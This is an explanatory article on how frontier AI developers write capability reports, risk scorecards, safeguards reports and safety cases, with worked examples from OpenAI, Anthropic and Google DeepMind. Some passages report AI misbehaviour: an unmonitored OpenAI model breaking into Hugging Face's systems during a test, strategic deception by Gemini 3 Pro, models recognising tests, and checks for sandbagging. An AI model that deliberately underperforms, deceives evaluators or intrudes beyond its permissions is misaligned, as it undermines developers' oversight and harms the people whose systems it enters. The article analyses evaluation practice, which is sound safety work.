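# Capability reports, risk scorecards and safeguards reports at frontier AI developers

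## What the reports are and how they came about

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write documents about how dangerous each new model could be and how well they have protected against the danger. When a model is ready, or far enough along to test, executives use these documents to decide whether customers may have it, whether staff may use it, and whether its training may continue. The executives do not run the tests themselves, so they rely on what the testers write down. People outside the company also rely on the testers' written accounts, but they have much less information.

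OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026 over Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company paused some of its work as a result. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the rules OpenAI had already set, a model at the next level down, High, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during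 development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Testers, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier-risk unit is the staff inside an AI developer who test models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm and report the results to decision-makers. At OpenAI this was the Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) charged the team with evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and with sending regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which has members from across the company and advises its leadership. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026 and described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The testing continued, and the Astra announcement came the next month.

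The unit follows a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which protections it must have at each level of dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR later counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for more protection under the developer's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help that enables a "novice", anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021, so repeating what a search engine already offered does not count.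 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, but the help must extend to deploying the weapon as well as making or obtaining it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The thresholds are also based on different harms. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no figures for catastrophe and refers instead to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Two companies that each announce that a model has reached a threshold have therefore not necessarily found the same thing.

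These thresholds describe real-world abilities rather than test scores, and nobody can observe directly whether, for example, a novice could now build a weapon. The frontier-risk unit has to infer this from written questions, practical exercises or simulated attacks, so the results need a report that explains the reasoning, not just a spreadsheet.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from contributing to the harm it could cause. The page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its policy includes an October 2024 plan with four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets what access, classifiers (AI models that screen prompts and answers as they pass), slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Safeguards also include protecting the model itself from theft.

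Developers decide which safeguards to switch on based on how capable they believe a model is, which they can misjudge. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing.

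### The document types

In a capability report (OpenAI's term is "Capabilities Report"), the frontier-risk unit compiles the test results and says whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The report covers what the model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. A scorecard is a much shorter document, a table that gives the model one risk level for each category of risk. OpenAI's original version had two ratings in each category, one before mitigations and one after.

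The safeguards report applies once a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. In it, the developer maps each route to severe harm to the protections against it, gives evidence that those protections work, and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Anthropic has published a similar but broader risk report periodically since February 2026. The company uses it to assess catastrophic risk across all its models, capabilities and mitigations together, including whether the benefits justify the risk.

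*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries outside AI and describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case sets out a claim and the evidence for each step towards it, so a critic can point to the step that fails.

Most outsiders learn of the test results from a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and safety measures. Some developers call it a "model card". System cards are much less detailed than the internal reports.

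### From model cards to safety cases

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 academic paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a short sheet on its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The paper was not about catastrophic risks. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for the language model GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 card covered some dangerous abilities, but no published rule yet tied a bad result to a consequence.

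In December 2023, OpenAI wrote a rule that based decisions about release and further development on a model's risk scorecard. After mitigations, a model had to score "medium" or below to be released to users, and "high" or below to be developed further. The company planned to update the scorecard frequently and acknowledged that its definitions of the levels were still speculative.

In version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic set out the capability report and the safeguards report as separate documents. In an early internal capability report, testers disclosed that some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated the model. The public learned of this from a short summary,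 so outsiders could see the weakness but could not check Anthropic's judgement about it.

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted both documents. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renamed the scorecard the Capabilities Report and added a separate Safeguards Report, both for the SAG to review. In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI writes that the adoption "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" and links to version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

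OpenAI's reasons for the update explain the split. The company wrote that it had been confident until then because even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon. While a model is too weak to do the harm, a finding about its capability is enough to justify release. Once it is capable enough, the case for release depends entirely on the safeguards, and a single "post-mitigation" rating gives a reviewer very little basis for judging whether they will hold.

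Google DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024. Since Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the company has put the framework's full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports and summarised them in its model cards.

Anthropic began moving to risk reports when it could no longer confidently rule out that its models had crossed a capability threshold. Under the older version of its policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher required a written argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that such determinations were getting harder and more subjective than it liked. It had already promised to write the argument for its stronger models regardless, and on 10 February 2026 it published the external version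 of a "sabotage risk report" for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy required risk reports covering all its deployed models.

The new policy also contains fewer requirements that a reader can check. Anthropic says it cannot currently specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough, so it asks for strong arguments instead of compliance with fixed safety levels. It concedes that, as a result, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and presents its main argument about misalignment as a series of numbered claims, which brings it close to a safety case.

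On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally meet the standard of a safety case, but called that an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case as rigorous for an AI model as for aviation or nuclear power.

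The larger change is in timing. Every earlier document in this line was mainly used shortly before a launch, but the Hugging Face break-in happened when there was no launch to review. The UK government's AI Security Institute took a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warning in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

| Date | Document | Developer or author |
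|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Model card, as an academic proposal | Mitchell and colleagues |
| 2022 and 2023 | System cards for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Scorecard, with ratings before and after mitigations | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Capability report and safeguards report (policy version 2.0) | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report (framework version 2) | OpenAI |
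| November 2025 | Framework report separate from the model card (Gemini 3 Pro) | Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | Risk report across all deployed models (policy version 3.0) | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Call for safety cases before frontier training runs continue | OpenAI |

### The frameworks in force in November 2026

OpenAI still works under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would replace the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. Outside organisations are to take part in the revision.

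OpenAI changed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2025. Originally a model had to find and develop exploits "across all software projects", but under the current wording, which Astra met, "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't set a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. For each Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote only that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate protections, so it put off specifying them until a model reached the threshold.

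No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's September post on Astra linked to the 2025 framework, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as in use in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had already introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before it goes to outside customers. The new framework may keep the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report beside the safety case or absorb them into it. Until it comes out, the two 2025 reports remain the published format for anyone writing for OpenAI's process.

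OpenAI has a second document in force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to show how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", but that it may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

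The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that can be confirmed is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic was still working under version 3 of the policy in the autumn. On 19 October, it recorded in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met the safety goal it had set itself under the policy for internal red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own safeguards). The latest listed version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

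## Writing the capability report

### Deciding whether a report is due

Developers update their models too often to investigate every version from scratch, so the frontier-risk unit starts by working out whether a new version needs a report at all. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

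- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agent (a system that carries out long tasks with tools) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it;
- a change in deployment conditions that makes the old reports inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
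- a small update, or a distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger one), that turns out unexpectedly strong.

The SAG decides doubtful cases. The last example is hard to apply, because nobody knows a small update is unexpectedly strong until someone tests it. OpenAI ordinarily requires nothing more when it distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased sharply.

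Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the first outside release of a new frontier model normally gets a full assessment, though the company may skip it for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff first compare the new checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with the last one they fully assessed, looking at its origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

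Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic also used a schedule. It checked whether six months had passed since the last comprehensive assessment, or whether "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown more than fourfold. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum post about the Responsible Scaling Policy, a critic objected that Anthropic promised to make this check only "routinely" and should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months. A fixed schedule helps developers catch gains that build up through better prompts and tools while the model itself stays the same.

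A report can also be due long before launch. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, its framework calls for testing a checkpoint at that stage. Now that OpenAI reviews models at several stages, a report has to state which checkpoint the unit tested and what use the developer is considering, since a finding about a sandboxed research model may not apply to a product with internet access.

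### Fixing the threat model and thresholds before testing

A threat model describes who might cause severe harm, by what steps, and how much an AI model would add at each step. Testers need one to know which abilities to measure. Google DeepMind staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years for the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They worked with one or two experts per case to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. OpenAI's biology tests similarly include questions on five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

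The unit then needs an indicative threshold for each automated test, meaning a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If staff choose the score after seeing the results, they can set it well above the model's result, even unintentionally. The plan also needs to specify the test conditions, including the number of attempts. If the indicative threshold were 60% of tasks solved, for example, a model might solve 40% on a single attempt but 75% when testers count the best of ten.

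Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels", to allow for progress between assessments. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the capability threshold too. That assumption depends on the pace of progress, so the company may move an alert threshold or test more often if the gap becomes too small.

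### Drawing out the model's full ability

OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could elicit. Testers therefore use the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. They also use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant. Otherwise, a refusal could look like a lack of capability when it comes from a safeguard that a jailbreak could remove. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

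How hard a developer should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on how hard others are likely to try. Google DeepMind accepts that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than it puts into assessing it, so it asks for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any outside group to try harder than its own researchers. There, it may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work.

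The report has to record this effort in enough detail for a reader to judge it. In an appendix, Google DeepMind describes the software that ran its cybersecurity tests. Before each action, the software made the model review what it had observed and check its strategy, and allowed up to five retries when an output contained an error. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and tools that earlier models lacked, including a custom web search and a reader for long files.

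Google DeepMind warns that these changes prevent a strict comparison with older models, so part of any improvement may come from better tools. Its appendix gives the older models' limit of 40 steps per attempt but not the longer limit for Gemini 3 Pro. The company also describes Gemini 3 Pro's attempt budget as larger than that of prior generations, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200.

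### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. A model that a unit tests for a few weeks may be in use for a year, with far more people looking for ways to get more out of it.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the cause could also be a poor prompt, a broken tool, a refusal, deliberate underperformance or bad luck.

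Luck can affect test results more than most readers expect. Suppose testers give a model 20 attempts at a simulated network attack and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* per attempt, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the testers can only exclude rates above about 14%. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would still fail all 20 about 36% of the time.

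An attacker can keep trying, so a 5% success rate per attempt gives a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. Even at a 1% rate, an attacker would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. In a real attack, a failure may alert the defenders, which makes 50 attempts less realistic than for a task at a desk. The 14% also applies only to the testers' set-up. A better scaffold could raise *p* itself, which repeated attempts with the old scaffold would not reveal.

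### Automated tests and deep dives

Before deployment, every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with indicative thresholds. They are fast enough to repeat for each release, but they measure proxies. Google DeepMind similarly says that the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

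"Deep dives" provide the slower evidence. OpenAI's examples are red-teaming by human experts, expert consultations, assessments by independent organisations and laboratory studies. The SAG can ask for one when the capability report doesn't give it enough evidence to make a recommendation. For example, after its first tests of Astra were inconclusive, OpenAI spent more than three weeks on further evaluations.

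Deep dives are slow, and the evidence may concern an older model by the time it arrives. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, co-funded and coordinated. The trial compared how well novices with access to language models and novices with only the internet did physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. Such a trial comes much closer to the actual threat than a written test does. However, the participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro.

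### Writing up the results

OpenAI requires the finished capability report to include the automated results and any observations that should affect how the SAG interprets them. The finding rests on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were, so the report should note when a test malfunctioned or produced odd transcripts, even if the score looks reassuring.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required more of the writer, dividing the work into a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and a capability decision. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said that the report would make "an affirmative case" that the model did not cross a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would then approve or deny the report, according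 to the commenter.

The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed. A writer who only has to compile results can report an ambiguous score and leave the judgment to the reviewers, but one who has to make an affirmative case must explain why the ambiguity doesn't undermine it. If there is no good explanation, the case fails. Requiring an affirmative case therefore puts the burden of proof on the people who want to treat the model as safe. It also gives them a reason to write like advocates, so the approach works only if the reviewers are willing to reject a report.

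A report can draw a third conclusion besides "reached" and "not reached". When Google DeepMind can't exclude, based on its evidence and threat models, that a model has reached a capability threshold, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies mitigations accordingly. For the invented network attack, an honest conclusion might read: "The model failed in all 20 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. We did not fine-tune it or test it with the strongest available scaffold. We cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold." Most readers would have found the result much more reassuring if the report had only listed "0/20" in a table.

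### A published example: Gemini 3 Pro

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached none of its capability thresholds and was acceptable for deployment. The table gives the thresholds in shortened form.

| Domain | Capability threshold | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Not reached |
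| Cybersecurity | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with expected harm at severe scale | Not reached |
| AI research | Fully automates any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost; or has substantially accelerated AI progress | Not reached |
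| Misalignment (exploratory) | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might significantly undermine human control | No result given |

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** Testers used multiple-choice benchmarks, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming. Scores rose significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, but not on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. The open-ended answers were mostly accurate but contained little that isn't already on the web, and they lacked the detail that a poorly resourced actor would need. Red-teamers compared the model's help at each stage of a scenario with what the internet alone would provide, and found that the model mostly saved time. On nuclear topics, the answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new. Outside testers, whom Google DeepMind doesn't name, rated the potential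 for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. Google DeepMind based its conclusion on expert judgement of all this material rather than on any single score.

**Cybersecurity.** The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older test set, where Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The model solved two of them through an unintended shortcut, but the company counted both because experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have succeeded without the shortcut. The result put the model above the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks with several stages, and it finished none of them. With the 75 attempts per challenge that the company lists for Gemini 3 Pro, zero successes on any one challenge would still allow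 a true success rate as high as about 4%. The report also doesn't give the number of stages the model completed before it failed, which would help a reader see how far it was from success.

**Harmful manipulation.** In a study with 610 participants, some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers measured changes in opinion and in willingness to donate or sign a petition. On most measures the model had significantly more influence than the flashcards. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative cues more often. Google DeepMind writes that the results did not come near the alert thresholds. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two models are equally persuasive, so the conclusion has to depend on the comparison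 with the thresholds.

**AI research.** Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, because the other two need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and for most tasks the best attempt counted. Google DeepMind placed the overall score "substantially below" the alert threshold and inferred that the model could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress. The text doesn't give the threshold's value. Google DeepMind later reported the average score as 1.04, on a scale where 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in February 2026, which was still below the threshold. The threshold is therefore above human level on these tasks, but readers can't tell how far it is above the models' scores.

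**Misalignment.** Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment, and 1 of 4 on stealth. Outside testers found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. This argument weakens as models improve. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its results on the others were uneven. The Gemini 3 Pro report also mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another. Small errors like this are worth catching because readers can't tell whether one test failed, was dropped or never existed.

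### How common failures show in the text

The usual signs of weak elicitation are a score reported without the number of attempts, the tools or the refusal rate, and tests run on a different version from the one that will launch. Google DeepMind disclosed that it ran its misalignment tests and its full set of chemical and biological tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran limited extra chemical and biological tests on the final version.

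A report that discloses weak elicitation also needs to show how much it matters. In its early capability report, described above, Anthropic admitted that some elicitation techniques were missing but rated the risk of serious underestimation as low. An employee on the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote more bluntly, in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the distance to the thresholds was large enough that better elicitation probably wouldn't have closed it. That argument can be sound if the report states the distance and estimates how much capability better elicitation usually adds. Without both figures, readers can't check whether the distance was large enough.

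A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, as with the 11 out of 12 in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned the harder set in advance. It also dropped several other cybersecurity tests because they added little information. The 0 out of 13 has the opposite weakness, because a model could improve a great deal before completing its first attack and still score zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company reported an increase in cyber capabilities without figures, which is one reason thezvi complained about the lack of detail in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

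Thresholds can change between reports. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical and biological risks. The company revised its framework in September 2025, and two months later it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new threshold, even though the model did better than its predecessor on some biology benchmarks. The company's explanation is that the revised method measures added real-world harm more directly. That may well be an improvement, and the company kept its mitigations. But it didn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, so readers can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new rule. Developers could solve this by reporting results under both the old and new thresholds once, each time a threshold changes.

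A developer can also move a threshold to a lower tier while barely changing its wording. In November 2025, Google DeepMind classed enough stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control as an exploratory critical level. The April 2026 version of its framework uses almost the same words for a "tracked" level, a new lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The change also brought a firmer rule for accepting the risk, which the exploratory level had lacked. Someone who compares only the headline "no critical level reached" across the two years would miss these changes.

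The hardest problem to detect from a score is a model recognising that it is being tested. A model might deliberately underperform to look safe, which researchers call "sandbagging". Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain, and its staff also read transcripts by hand for AI research and misalignment. In several of those transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that its environment was artificial. In one, it wrote of its instructions: "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints". The staff found no case of sandbagging.

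These checks depend on the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of the transcripts it analysed as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the output, which supports using them, but the checks would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that down. OpenAI proposes responding to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by basing the assessment on a conservative upper bound of the results in which the model did not hold back. If a capability report gives only scores and doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts, readers can't tell whether the unit looked for sandbagging.

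## Turning the evidence into a risk level

Developers sort test results into a few risk levels and decide in advance what each level requires, because executives can't apply a release rule to a collection of test scores. OpenAI's scorecard of December 2023 is the easiest example to follow, although the company dropped it after 16 months.

### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act on its own, copy itself or do AI research. It rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. The table gives shortened versions of OpenAI's definitions.

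| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with tasks like translation | Makes attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-protected targets alone, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
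| CBRN | No more useful than textbooks or search engines | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the laboratory cycle itself |
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a low-quality article | As persuasive as typical human writing or conversation | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
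| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully alone |

The scorecard had a fifth row, "unknown unknowns", for dangers that nobody had identified yet. OpenAI promised to keep looking for them and to add new categories as they emerged. It defined no levels for this row, so it is unclear what a "low" rating would have meant.

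The levels mean different things in different categories. In CBRN, the step from medium to high depends mostly on who gets the help, since medium covers experts and high covers people with something like an introductory biology course. In cybersecurity, the same step depends on how much of an attack the model can carry out on its own. The rules nevertheless treated a "high" the same way in every category.

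For the pre-mitigation rating in each category, testers were to look for the "worst known case" by testing, without safeguards, both the base model with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation rating, they were to run the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place.

### How the rules worked

As mentioned earlier, a model had to be medium or below after mitigations for release, and high or below for further development. OpenAI exempted work that made a model safer from the limit on development. Two more rules depended on the pre-mitigation rating:

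- If a model reached high, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen security so that nobody could steal the model and bypass the safeguards.
- At critical, it also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

The highest rating in any category set the overall level, so three low ratings could not compensate for one high rating.

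OpenAI's framework includes a sample scorecard with made-up ratings. The table shows that scorecard next to a second invented case, "Model X", with the overall level added for both.

| Category | OpenAI's sample: before | After | Model X: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| CBRN | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
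| Model autonomy | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In OpenAI's sample scorecard, the model gets a medium rating for persuasion because its articles and long conversations change political beliefs more than human ones do. It fails several other persuasion tests, such as raising donations or writing a convincing phishing email, but the strongest results determine the level, not the average. For autonomy, the model can buy server space when given extensive scaffolding, but it fails once the mitigations are in place, so the rating falls to low.

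Model X is rated high in cybersecurity before mitigations, so OpenAI would have to strengthen security and could not release the model as it is. Suppose the company trains the model to refuse requests for attacks and limits access to vetted security firms, which the framework accepted as a possible mitigation. If testers then rerun the evaluations and rate the model medium, the company may release it. The medium rating in CBRN did not restrict release, because the rules allowed release at that level without mitigations.

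If someone then found a jailbreak that restored the hacking ability, the post-mitigation rating would go back to high. OpenAI would have to withdraw the model until it had a fix, but could keep developing it. The rules for development also applied to forecasts. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a better prompting technique suggests that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, and the company halts training until it has mitigations that keep the rating at high.

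OpenAI could sell a model rated medium, so the threshold for "high" mattered a lot. A model that helped experts create a known biological threat was rated only medium, because OpenAI reasoned that people who already have the expertise add limited risk when they get such help. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the idea of tying release to test results in advance but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

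### What OpenAI published

OpenAI did not publish scorecard results straight away. *GPT-4o system card*, a LessWrong post, criticized this before OpenAI published ratings in August 2024 in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which covered a model that worked with text, images and sound. A month later, OpenAI (2024) published ratings for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

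| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Medium |

OpenAI's Preparedness team used "indicators" to link particular test results to possible risk levels. When a model met or came close to an indicator's threshold, the SAG analysed the data further and then decided on the actual level.

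OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk solely because of its persuasion results. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put it marginally over a threshold that OpenAI had registered in advance. The SAG recommended the medium rating for the model before mitigations. Since mitigations should only lower a rating, medium was low enough to permit release.

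OpenAI rated the o1 models medium risk in CBRN because they could help experts with the operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. It judged that they did not enable non-experts to reproduce one, because a model can't replace hands-on laboratory skills. The SAG gave the models the same ratings after mitigations as before, "to err on the side of caution". Results from the hacking tests supported this decision. The final o1-preview, with its safety training, solved about as many challenges as the version without it, so the training had not visibly reduced the model's hacking ability.

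OpenAI had also promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accuses the company of ignoring that commitment. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, did test both GPT-4o and the o1 models, but they used their own tasks rather than checking OpenAI's results.

### Why OpenAI dropped the form

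OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from version 2 of its framework, in April 2025, because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, according to the change log. It also stopped rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach", and began to assess each safeguard separately.

The second reason is convincing. Suppose a safeguarded model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions. Its score drops to 2% at most, and its post-mitigation rating falls to low. A user with a working jailbreak can still get most of the answers, so the rating reflects how the model responds to users who don't try to jailbreak it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise critical of the company, agrees that the old method was "totally inadequate" for this reason.

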